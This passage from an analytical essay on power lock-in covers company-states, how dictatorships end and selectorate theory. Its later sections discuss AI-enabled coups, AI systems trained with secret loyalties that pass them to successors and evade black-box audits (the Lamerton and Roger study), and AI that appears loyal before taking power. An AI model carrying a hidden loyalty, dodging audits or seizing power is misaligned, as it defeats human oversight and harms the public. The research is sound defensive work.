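All four companies lost, which supports the reply that states always win if we consider only London, Brussels and Washington. But in India, the East India Company fought and beat a long series of states, including the Marathas by 1820. Roy estimates that the Mughal provinces had revenue of £38 million around 1708. By 1853, the remaining Indian states had £13 million between them, and the Company had £21 million.

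The Company was finally defeated by a stronger state that had authority over it. Similarly, Leopold depended on recognition from other powers and on Belgian money, Pullman on an Illinois charter, and Standard Oil on American property law. Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), a comparative history of company-states, argues that European rulers used such companies when their ambitions were larger than their means, and stopped using them as their own states grew stronger from the late eighteenth century. An Independent Institute review highlights the book's further argument that the companies had to balance power against profit, and that power became expensive. If Phillips and Sharman are right, the outcome depended on the relative strength of the company and the state above it, so a state might not prevail over a company that grew faster than it did.

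Describing these reversals as "winning" also obscures who gained power. India passed to a Crown that Indians could not vote out and that stayed until 1947, and the Congo passed to a colonial administration that stayed until 1960. In Rhodesia, which Lowes and Montero mention as a colony that was entirely a company concession, the British South Africa Company gave up the government to a white settler minority in 1923. The inhabitants of all three places had to get rid of a second ruler, so reversal brought them very little of what "winning" suggests. Pullman and Chile were the only cases in which power went to people who had been subject to it, and in both places those people had votes that counted.

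The claim hardly applies to Chile and Singapore, where the rulers controlled the state themselves. The same problem arises with Nazi rule, which ended in military defeat, and Soviet rule, which collapsed from within.

Four cases are weak evidence about whether governing companies can keep power permanently. If half of all such companies did, four picked at random would still all lose it one time in sixteen, so even a fair sample of this size could not rule out that rate with much confidence. This sample is also biased, because the four are famous partly for how they fell. The two that governed colonies belonged to the same European system of empires, so whatever weakened one probably weakened the other. Adding more chartered companies would not fix this, since they too held their powers from European states. The cases do establish that even a company with a large army and a century of rule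 can lose power to a legislature. They give no basis for estimating the odds for a company with no stronger state above it, because none of the four was ever in that position.

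## How dictatorships have ended

Parliament could take India from the East India Company because it controlled the Company's charter. A dictator normally has no such authority above him, so dictatorships are better evidence of what happens to power that nobody is entitled to revoke. Most have ended anyway, though some kinds have lasted much longer than others.

### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) separates two conflicts every dictator must manage, one with the people he rules and one with the elite who help him rule. By his count, elite insiders removed 205 (68 per cent) of the 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16. The count leaves out rulers who died naturally or stepped down under their regime's own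 rules.

Two Ugandan regimes fell within a decade, the first to an insider coup and the second to a foreign defeat. In January 1971 Idi Amin, the army commander, seized power while President Milton Obote was abroad. Amin brought in soldiers from different ethnic groups and pushed Obote's party aside, so the coup replaced the whole ruling group and not just its leader. In late 1978 Amin's troops invaded Tanzania. Tanzanian forces and Ugandan exiles drove them back and captured Kampala in April 1979.

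Popular revolt rarely works without help from inside the regime. Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, who had ruled Tunisia since 1987, fled in January 2011 after weeks of protest. Officers and officials who had served him then cooperated in a move to democracy. The democracy lasted ten years, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021. Similar protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, but a new dictatorship under Muslim clerics followed.

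A ruler's death gives people who have been waiting for change an opportunity, though they may not take it. When Franco died in November 1975, his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, used the powers he inherited to support free elections, which Spain held in June 1977.

Rulers can also negotiate an end to their rule. South Africa's white minority government legalised the African National Congress in February 1990 and negotiated with it for most of the next four years. The outgoing government got seats in the first democratic cabinet and job protection for its civil servants, which made losing power tolerable.

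Finally, a dictatorship can end when its elite stops believing in it. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet secret police, army and interior ministry tried to take over the government and save the old system. They formally commanded all the force they needed, but their units did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. Loss of belief is hard to measure, and it was probably one of several causes, since the Soviet state was also running out of money and losing control of its republics.

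These categories overlap. Insiders deserted Ben Ali in the same month that he faced a revolt, so a researcher who can record only one cause must decide which was decisive.

### How long different kinds of regime last

A dictatorship often survives the fall of its dictator. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) separates the two by defining a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from and who can restrain them. It identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It counts a regime as ended when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when a government with different rules is installed by force, or when the ruling group itself changes those rules.

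On this measure the average dictator lasted about seven years before others removed him, and the average regime about twice as long. Regimes survived their leader's fall about half the time. When a regime collapsed, another autocracy replaced it in more than half of cases. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* reports a similar pattern for leaders: only 20 per cent of their exits between 1950 and 2012 led to democracy. The share was 45 per cent after revolts and 10 per cent after coups. In a recent example, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and took him to New York for trial, but his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over much the same government.

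Geddes (1999) found in *What Do We Know about Democratization after Twenty Years?* that how a dictatorship ends depends heavily on the type of regime. The paper compared regimes run by the military as an institution, regimes run by a single party, and personalist regimes, which are run by one person whom neither an army nor a party can restrain.

| Type of regime | Average length of those that had ended by 1998 | Average age of those still in power in 1998 | Share still in power in 1998 | Average share that fell in each five-year period |
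|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 11% | 35% |
| Personalist | 15.1 years | 18.8 years | 16% | 20% |
| Single-party | 22.7 years | 35.1 years | 50% | 8% |

The first column understates how durable single-party regimes are. Its average leaves out the half that had not ended, and those had already lasted longer than the ones that fell.

Personalist regimes look less durable in the later data. Geddes and colleagues found that the median regime across all types lasted 14 years, but the median military regime and the median personalist regime each lasted eight. Part of the change comes from using medians, which a few very long dictatorships cannot raise. The 1999 figures also left out every regime that lasted less than three years. Monarchies were the most stable, with about a 2 per cent chance of falling in a given year, compared with about 13 per cent for military regimes.

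Some of the parties' advantage comes from the definitions. Geddes counted a dominant party as still in power until it lost an election and left, even where outside observers had judged its elections free and fair. When she reclassified six such countries as democracies, the share of single-party regimes still in power fell from half to a third, which still leaves them well ahead. A more serious worry is that parties may last because it takes a strong party to take over a state. The Cold War also helped them survive. As Soviet support disappeared, 26 per cent of single-party regimes fell between 1990 and 1994, about three times their usual rate.

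Geddes uses two simple games to explain why parties hold power longer than armies. In the party game, the leader's faction and a rival faction both do best by sharing office. With her illustrative numbers, the rivals get 8 if they share office, 3 if the leader excludes them but the party still governs, and nothing if the whole party loses office. The leader's faction gets 10 by including the rivals and 9 by excluding them. Neither side gains by bringing the party down, so most members wait to see who wins a leadership struggle and then support the winner.

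Officers in a military government can return to the barracks with their rank and pay intact. They fear a civil war inside the army most. In Geddes's second game, most officers slightly prefer the barracks and a minority slightly prefer to govern, but both groups mainly want to be on the same side. When a military government splits, its officers can stay united by returning to the barracks. The same desire for unity helps to decide whether a coup succeeds. Spain's attempted coup of 1981 failed largely because the king telephoned senior commanders to say that he would resist it, and one of the plotters later said that next time they should cut his phone line.

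A strongman's followers have nothing to go back to if he falls, and they may lose their income, their freedom or their lives, so they stay loyal as long as he can pay them. Personalist regimes are weakest at succession, because their rulers tend to remove anyone able enough to replace them. Of the 51 personalist regimes in Geddes's data, only four lasted more than a short time after the founder died or lost power. Eight were still in office in 1998, and some of those had never had a succession, so a fairer figure is four of the 43 that had ended, or about one in eleven. In three of the four, power went to a relative of the ruler by blood or marriage. The fourth was Portugal, where Salazar's chosen successor, Marcello Caetano, lasted six years.

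Fear of what will happen to them after they lose power also makes strongmen reluctant to bargain. After losing office, 69 per cent of personalist rulers were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 per cent of the leaders of dominant parties. More than 80 per cent of personalist collapses involved force. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force became democracies, while nearly three-quarters of those that ended without force did. Geddes and colleagues did not control for other differences between these countries, so the gap does not prove that avoiding force produces democracy.

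### The totalitarian regimes

Geddes, Wright and Frantz sorted regimes by who governs, but totalitarian regimes also differ from other dictatorships in how much of life they try to control. There have been few totalitarian regimes, and foreign armies ended two of them before anyone could learn whether they would outlive their founders.

German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944. He survived, and the regime fought on until Allied armies had occupied most of the country. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. In that time they murdered about a quarter of the population, according to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Their raids on Vietnam led it to invade and remove them from power. Hun Sen, a former Khmer Rouge commander, became prime minister in the regime that Vietnam installed, and in 2023 he handed the post to his son. The Nazis and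 the Khmer Rouge both attacked stronger neighbours, or coalitions of them. If their ideologies made such wars likely, their defeats were partly a result of those ideologies.

After Stalin and Mao died, terror declined in the Soviet Union and China, but the Communist Party stayed in power in both countries. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his colleagues began to release more than a million prisoners. In December they had his feared police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, shot, and in 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin to a closed session of the party congress. They had selfish reasons to do this, since they had all lived in danger under Stalin. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension. The Soviet Communist Party kept power for 38 years after Stalin's death.

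Mao Zedong died in September 1976. Within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was the dominant leader, and over the next few years he let peasants farm for themselves and allowed private business to grow. The Chinese Communist Party has now governed for 77 years under six main leaders: Mao, Hua, Deng, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. Its next succession may be less orderly than earlier ones, because China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 and Xi has no obvious heir.

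North Korea is the strongest evidence that totalitarian rule can survive its founder. Kim Il Sung led the state from 1948 until he died in 1994. His son Kim Jong Il ruled until he died in 2011, and his grandson Kim Jong Un has ruled since. Two successions in 78 years produced nothing like the Soviet retreat from Stalinism. A son whose only claim to rule is his father's name has a strong reason to protect that name, and Khrushchev had no such reason to protect Stalin's. Kim Il Sung also prepared the succession early, and the party presented Kim Jong Il as a leader in 1980, fourteen years before he took over. Kim Jong Un had much less time to prepare, and in 2013 he had his uncle Jang Song Thaek, the most powerful man around him, executed.

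North Korea's Kim family kept power through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. Chinese support helped, and since 2006 nuclear weapons have made an invasion much riskier. Hereditary succession alone would not have been enough. Haiti's François Duvalier also passed power to his son, who fled in 1986. Hafez al-Assad of Syria did the same in 2000, and Bashar al-Assad then survived more than a decade of civil war with Russian and Iranian help. The Assads' 54-year rule ended in late 2024, when rebels took Damascus in less than two weeks because Bashar's allies were busy elsewhere and much of his army would not fight.

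### Caplan's argument

Most totalitarian regimes were short-lived. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), his contribution to a book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was inherent in the regimes or their opponents were lucky, and concluded that luck played a large part. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises him as saying that these regimes ended either in military defeat or because new leaders relaxed the system after a succession.

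Caplan thought that the existence of freer countries made succession riskier for a totalitarian state. In extracts from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he argued that to keep up with those countries, the state must let its future leaders learn how they work, and some of those leaders will lose faith in the system. If it shuts out foreign influence, it falls dangerously far behind. He saw two ways out of this dilemma. Technology could solve the succession problem, perhaps by prolonging a ruler's life or by helping the regime find doubters before they rose through the ranks. In a passage reproduced in a later Econlib post, he suggested that a party might use genetic tests to exclude people inclined to critical thinking. A world government would be another way out, because it could remove the outside examples.

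The legal scholar Ilya Somin built on this on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. He argued that free rival countries have been the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes, because they might invade or show the regime's people that life is better elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would face neither danger. But Somin guessed that even if a world government existed, the chance of its becoming totalitarian within a century or two was "far less than 50%".

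China does not fit Caplan's argument well. Its leaders did what he thought would endanger a regime like theirs: they sent students abroad, copied foreign methods and opened the economy. Mao's system disappeared, as Caplan would expect, but the Communist Party became richer and stronger. Foreign examples changed how the party used its power without weakening its hold on it. North Korea stayed closed and fell far behind South Korea, yet its regime is still in power 35 years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Apparently, a nuclear-armed state with one powerful ally can fall far behind before its regime is in danger.

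Caplan also put the chance that totalitarians will come to rule the whole world in the next thousand years, and that their government will then last at least a thousand more, at 5 per cent. He called this his unconditional probability, which means it already allows for the chance that no world government ever forms. It is not an estimate of the chance of dictatorship this century, or an estimate about artificial intelligence.

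Caplan had little evidence for his number, and he himself mentioned the "complexity and guesswork" involved. He did not use a statistical model, and the history behind the number consists of a handful of regimes, none of which governed the world or lasted a century. He wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over this danger and that anyone frightened by the chapter was taking him too seriously. He also wanted to make the political point that people who want a world government to deal with other catastrophes might create a worse catastrophe.

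80,000 Hours multiplied several guesses to get a figure below 1 per cent for roughly the next century. One guess was a 5 per cent chance that a dictator would make his rule permanent if he tried and technology allowed it. The result is close to Caplan's estimate, which would be about half a per cent a century if spread evenly over a thousand years. Their agreement adds hardly any support, because the two estimates describe different events and the people at 80,000 Hours had read Caplan.

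### Whether companies would last like parties

Single-party regimes have lasted much longer than regimes built around one strongman. A leader's death usually ends a strongman's regime, but a ruling party can survive it. If companies behave like parties, this record suggests that rule by a company, with its board and layers of managers, would be harder to reverse than rule by one man, even though some people might fear it less.

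Armies are also organisations, with ranks, rules and routine succession, but military regimes have given up power sooner than other dictatorships, so being an organisation is not enough to make a regime last. Geddes attributes the difference to what members lose when their organisation stops ruling. Officers lose less than party officials, who lose most of their prospects if the party falls. The staff of a technology company today seem more like officers, because an engineer who leaves can find a similar job elsewhere. OpenAI's employees used that freedom in 2023, when they threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. If one company became the only worthwhile employer in its field, its staff would be closer to the position of party officials.

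Promises about the future also hold a party together. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni argues that a dictator can credibly share power through a party if the party really controls appointments and its members expect it to last. Members then have reason to wait their turn instead of plotting. Companies make similar promises through promotions and shares that employees receive over several years. But employees can rely on those promises partly because a court will enforce them. If a company captured the courts, its own executives would lose that protection and would have to trust the person at the top, much as a dictator's lieutenants do.

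Some companies are run largely by one person, even if they have a board. Geddes classed Juan Perón's Argentina as personalist even though Perón had founded a party, because he kept nearly all decisions about policy and appointments for himself. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. If Meta governed a country, it would look more like a personalist regime than a party regime. The comparison isn't perfect, since a founder with secure voting control has less to fear from a talented deputy than a dictator does and can more safely keep one.

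A company would also lack the broad membership that helps ruling parties survive bad times. Parties recruit ambitious people from poor villages as well as from the capital, and they can offer critics posts or a few seats in parliament. China's Communist Party has about 100 million members. Even a very large technology company employs only a tiny fraction of the people who use its products, and users have no career to lose if it falls. In the year before single-party regimes fell, income per person had dropped by about 4 per cent on average, whereas military regimes fell after a year of slight growth. Parties could withstand such losses partly because they controlled the state and its taxes. An ordinary company has to pay its staff from sales, and even the East India Company, which had tax revenue from Bengal, needed a rescue in 1773.

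The leaders of an ordinary company can also lose power without being ruined. Rockefeller grew richer after the courts broke up Standard Oil, so he had much less reason to fight to the end than a dictator who expects prison. That would change if the leaders had broken serious laws to gain power, because giving it up would expose them to punishment.

So the record of ruling parties does not apply to technology companies as they are now. It would apply better to a company whose staff had nowhere else to go, whose founder had given up personal control and which could tax. Even then, long rule would not amount to lock-in. Geddes and colleagues measured how long the same group kept power, not whether it kept its aims, and China's party has stayed in office partly by abandoning much of Mao's programme. The East India Company changed just as much, having stopped trading 25 years before it lost India.

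## What rulers need from other people, and how automation changes it

The East India Company lost control of India after its Indian soldiers mutinied, and Bashar al-Assad fell when much of his army would not fight for him. Both rulers depended on people who could refuse orders. Advanced AI might one day do those people's work, and a ruler who did not need them would have much less reason to fear them.

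### The winning coalition

Selectorate theory models this dependence. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was nearly the whole electorate, because almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to the top. This meant the leadership could easily replace a disloyal official. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but his winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and his own clan. Leopold's winning coalition in the Congo was the colony's armed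 force, the Force Publique.

Rulers can reward supporters with public goods that benefit everyone, such as courts and schools, or with private goods, such as contracts and permission to take bribes. A ruler who needs only a few supporters can make each of them rich, but one who needs millions does better by governing well, because he cannot enrich them all. According to Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, this is why leaders who impoverish their countries often stay in office longer than those who make them richer.

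Supporters will desert if a challenger offers them more, but they risk being left out of his coalition after he wins. He also needs only W supporters and can choose them from all S candidates, so in the simplest version of the model a defector has a W/S chance of a place in the next coalition.

Suppose a ruler has 100 units of private rewards to hand out in each period and needs 10 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000. A loyal supporter receives 10 units. A defector has a 10 in 1,000 chance of receiving the same 10 units, which is worth 0.1 units on average, or a hundredth of what a loyal supporter receives.

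That example makes defection look worse than it usually is. In the formal model in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008), a challenger pays defectors in full during the first period, because he cannot win without them. Once he is secure, he replaces them with people he prefers, and only then does the W/S chance apply. Suppose that each supporter values a reward next period at 90 per cent of the same reward now, and that the challenger offers his ten backers everything he has, 10 units each. The ruler can match this by paying each of his ten supporters about 1.01 units every period, or about 10 units in total, and keep the other 90. If he needed 500 of the 1,000 people, he would have to pay about 18 units in total, because defectors would have an even chance of a place in the next coalition and so less to fear.

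The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects to the model because members of a small coalition often have power of their own and do not lose everything when the ruler falls. The military regimes that Geddes studied support this objection, since their officers could return to the barracks with their rank and pay. The model fits a strongman's followers better.

### Replacing supporters with machines

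Neither of these papers is about AI, so applying their model to automation is an illustration, not one of their results. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a post on a discussion forum for effective altruists, applies the model to AI directly and predicts that politics will favour ever smaller groups as AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues similarly, without the algebra, that even dictators need a coalition to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that the coalition's members can turn against them.

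The table is for the ruler in the example, assuming that machines gradually take over his supporters' work. The last column uses the fuller model, with the same 90 per cent assumption.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Share of each loyal supporter | Average share after defecting | Payment each supporter requires in the fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.1 | 2.01 |
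| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10.01 |
| 0 | – | – | – |

Defecting is worth 0.1 in every row, because a place in a smaller coalition is worth more but is harder to get. Loyalty therefore becomes more attractive by comparison as the coalition shrinks. The ruler pays about 10 units in total whether he needs ten supporters or one, because a person who is harder to do without can demand more. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's game, a single coalition member who changes sides is enough to bring the ruler down, so even the last supporter has power over him. The payments and the chance of removal from within disappear only when the number of supporters he needs reaches zero. He would still face revolt, invasion and his own death. On this model, automating most of an army matters less than replacing the last few people who could stop it.

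A purge would enrich the supporters who survive it, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that most supporters oppose one because they cannot be sure of surviving. Leaders therefore carry out purges by surprise. In July 1979, six days after becoming president, Saddam Hussein called Iraq's leading officials to a meeting and announced that he had discovered a plot. He read out 68 names one by one, and guards led the men away. The officials who remained cheered when they realised they were safe. The regime executed 22 of the 68 men.

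A ruler could present automation as a way to save money, which would attract less attention than a purge. But automation would be slower, since it takes years to build and test machines that can replace an army. Generals who realized they would be replaced could object while the ruler still needed them.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss a faster danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), which examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons research and hacking, which was far beyond the systems available at the time. They identify three risk factors.

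The most direct way for leaders to depend less on other people is to use an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse illegal orders, whereas a developer could train AI systems to obey one person. Leaders could plausibly justify this, because a president is the commander-in-chief and a chief executive runs the company. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do when a court and a president disagree about the law. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys robots during an international crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first.

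A second danger is a secret loyalty, a disposition trained into an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its stated purpose. Unlike a human spy, a model with such a loyalty can run as a huge number of copies. If AI systems also did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. An army might then inspect a system carefully before buying it and still be too late, because the systems that designed it were already disloyal.

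The last risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies may keep dangerous capabilities from the public for good reasons and also restrict most of their own staff, while senior executives or officials exempt themselves. This imbalance in access would grow as a developer's lead over its rivals increased and as AI replaced the researchers who now need access to do their jobs.

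These risks reinforce one another. An executive whose AI staff openly obey him could order them to plant secret loyalties in the next generation of AI. Today, many human colleagues might notice, but the AI staff would have replaced them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone organising something that large has to persuade the people involved that it is at least acceptable.

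### A head of state and a company executive

A head of state starts with lawful command of soldiers, police and officials. He does not have to hide that government systems obey him, because he can say they are supposed to. But he lacks the technology, so he needs a company or a government laboratory to build it, and he needs courts and legislators to let him use it. He can also move gradually. Forethought notes that governments hold many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could enforce minor laws only against his opponents, or replace the officials at an electoral commission who might have refused to help him.

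A company executive starts with control of the models but no army. He is subject to a state, as the East India Company's directors were, but has no ocean to keep it at a distance. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI: exploiting a command structure that gives one person too much authority, using secret loyalties, hacking, and quickly and secretly building a private force. The first three work only if the state's own forces already use autonomous systems widely. The fourth would require an industrial base that no AI company has.

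The executive therefore depends on choices that governments have not yet made, such as whether to buy military AI from a single supplier. A head of state is the more immediate danger because he can order or buy AI models, while an executive can't buy an army. However, an executive's attempt to take power would be harder to see coming, because people don't expect a company's products to follow its executive's orders.

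If an executive did succeed, the result might be rule by one man rather than by a company. He would no longer need the board, shareholders and managers who had helped him, and could replace them with AI, as a dictator could replace his generals. A company that had automated its staff would have given up what makes ruling parties last. It would be closer to a personalist dictatorship and would have the same trouble with succession.

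### When governments stop needing citizens

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and economies serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles one at a time, institutions could drift away from people's interests even if nobody planned it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this weakening of the incentive to serve people the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists and political scientists see in some countries rich in oil or minerals.

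According to 80,000 Hours, a government gains by looking after its citizens even if it does not care about them, because healthy, educated people are more productive and so pay more tax. This reason would disappear if AI companies provided nearly all public revenue. Elections might continue, but they would have less effect on what the government did. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) goes further, suggesting that elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. It presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

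Researchers disagree widely about when AI might make this possible. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047. For the automation of all occupations, the 50 per cent date was 2116.

History gives the argument some support. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026) reviews research on why past elites shared power with people who had none. The better explanations are that rulers needed mass armies, educated workers and taxes to pay for wars, and gave people political rights in return. Von Knebel finds little evidence that well-armed citizens frightened them into it. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. But military need doesn't explain every case, since New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. A theory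 of how democracy began also doesn't tell us what would end it. Von Knebel treats the two questions separately, and cites a study in which countries that became democracies saw income per person rise by about 20 per cent. If democracy still produced better decisions after automation, a government would have some reason to keep it.

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, because oil brings in a lot of money and requires few workers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that the political effect of such income depends on whether the government faces a threat of revolution. Governments with income from natural resources or foreign aid responded to such threats by restricting public goods, which in their theory include the free press and the freedom to assemble, and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments that depended on their citizens' work responded by providing more public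 goods and becoming more democratic. If AI revenue has the same effect, the danger would come when people who had lost their jobs began to protest.

Other researchers doubt that the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm to democracy began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil that foreign companies had owned. If they are right, the harm depends on who receives the money. Norway discovered its large oil fields in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and voters there have kept control of the revenue ever since.

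The comparison with oil states may also overstate the danger of automation in some ways and understate it in others. The rulers of Qatar and Kuwait do not need most of their citizens' labour, yet they spend heavily on those citizens' housing, health care and public-sector jobs. In these countries, oil has reduced people's political power more than their comfort. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and police. When protests threatened Bahrain's monarchy in 2011, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to help it. AI that could replace soldiers and police would remove this dependence, so it could do more damage than the record of oil states suggests.

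Norway's experience suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. Citizens who can still vote and strike could use that power to secure a lasting share of AI revenue. They would have much less leverage if they waited until the government no longer needed their work.

### What staff and boards can still do

AI companies today depend heavily on their staff. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

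In the language of selectorate theory, the winning coalition at OpenAI was the staff, and they used their power to protect the chief executive. If AI systems had been doing their work, the letter would have been an empty threat. The dismissal would probably have held if those systems had obeyed the directors, but if they had obeyed Altman personally, the directors might have had a legal right to remove him and no practical way to do it. Automation would therefore favour whoever controlled the systems, whether that was the chief executive or the board, so boards have reason to settle in advance who will control them.

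Staff have also used this leverage against their managers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter puts pressure on managers only if they believe the signatories might stop work and would be hard to replace. Automated research would make employees easier to replace, so those who want binding limits on their companies have more bargaining power now than they are likely to have later.

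### Obedience, hardware and precedent

One objection is that advanced AI might not obey anyone. Forethought agrees that few people would attempt a coup with obviously unreliable systems. But a ruler might use systems that only appeared loyal. The coup could then succeed until the systems took power for themselves, which would be bad for the ruler and no better for everyone else.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Such states depend on powerful, unaccountable security agencies, and AI can cross the borders those agencies guard. Hackers, including AI agents, could attack a regime's systems from anywhere, and an automated army would be an especially valuable target. But this weakness helps would-be usurpers as well as democrats, and Forethought lists hacking among the ways to stage a coup. The insecurity could therefore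 bring down one ruler after another without returning power to the public.

Force also requires hardware, and people to build and repair it. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but accepts that robots need major technical advances before they can match people at every task. Until then, the people who run data centres, power stations and chip factories would be part of any ruler's winning coalition. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* describes AI infrastructure as centralised and vulnerable, so a few of these people could do a lot of damage. Forethought replies that a plotter does not need to automate everything. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside. This is a good answer for seizing power, but to keep the electricity on during a general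 strike, the new ruler would need automation across much of the economy.

The historical record is the best reason for doubt. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but both Forethought and 80,000 Hours accept that they almost never happen in mature democracies. Forethought explains this by the loyalty of soldiers, who support democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Machines would have no such loyalty unless someone trained it into them. If this explanation is correct, we can learn little from the record about a country with an automated army. For now, every country's soldiers are human, so the record is still a good guide.

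The record is much less reassuring about elected leaders who dismantle checks on their own power. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study finding that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once this process has begun. Such a leader needs compliant officials more than robots, and AI can do office work long before it can fight.

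### Audits for secret loyalties

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty tries to find out whether a model serves someone it is not supposed to serve. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Joe Kwon and colleagues, reports that one widely used model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That description fits Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users caught the model searching for Musk's opinions. xAI said the model had inferred on its own that it should match its maker's views. If so, the behaviour would not count as a secret loyalty under Kwon's definition, which, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains, requires someone to have caused it on purpose and kept it hidden. Users noticed the searches only because Grok displayed them, and the case shows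 how hard it would be to prove intent from a model's behaviour alone.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a loyalty deliberately planted in a model. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held certain extreme views. The models did this in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that lacked the trigger or were about a different politician.

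The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. Lamerton and Roger gave them different amounts of information and tried five standard techniques, 30 times each on every model. Auditors who did not know whom the model served never caught it, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour, and an automated auditing agent without the name did no better. Auditors who knew the politician's name did a little better, but no technique succeeded in more than 17 per cent of attempts on any of the three models, and some never worked.

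Screening the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for signs of trouble. When one in eight training conversations was planted, five of the seven that received the highest rating were planted ones. At one in sixteen, three of the five top-rated conversations were planted, and at one in thirty-two, one of three was. These numbers are very small, and the monitor missed many planted conversations, since a sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about twelve. Still, a single suspicious example may be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more skilful attacker might disguise the data so well that no monitor would find it.

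These were small models with a crude loyalty, and a real one could be easier or harder to find. A loyalty broad enough to support a coup would have to affect a model's behaviour in many situations, which would give auditors more chances to notice it, but a more capable model might also be better at hiding it. Only a few people could benefit from such a plot, so auditors can test for loyalty to each of them by name. Company leaders and heads of state are the obvious candidates. The LessWrong post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds foreign governments, which it predicts will have agents inside the leading companies by the time AI automates research.

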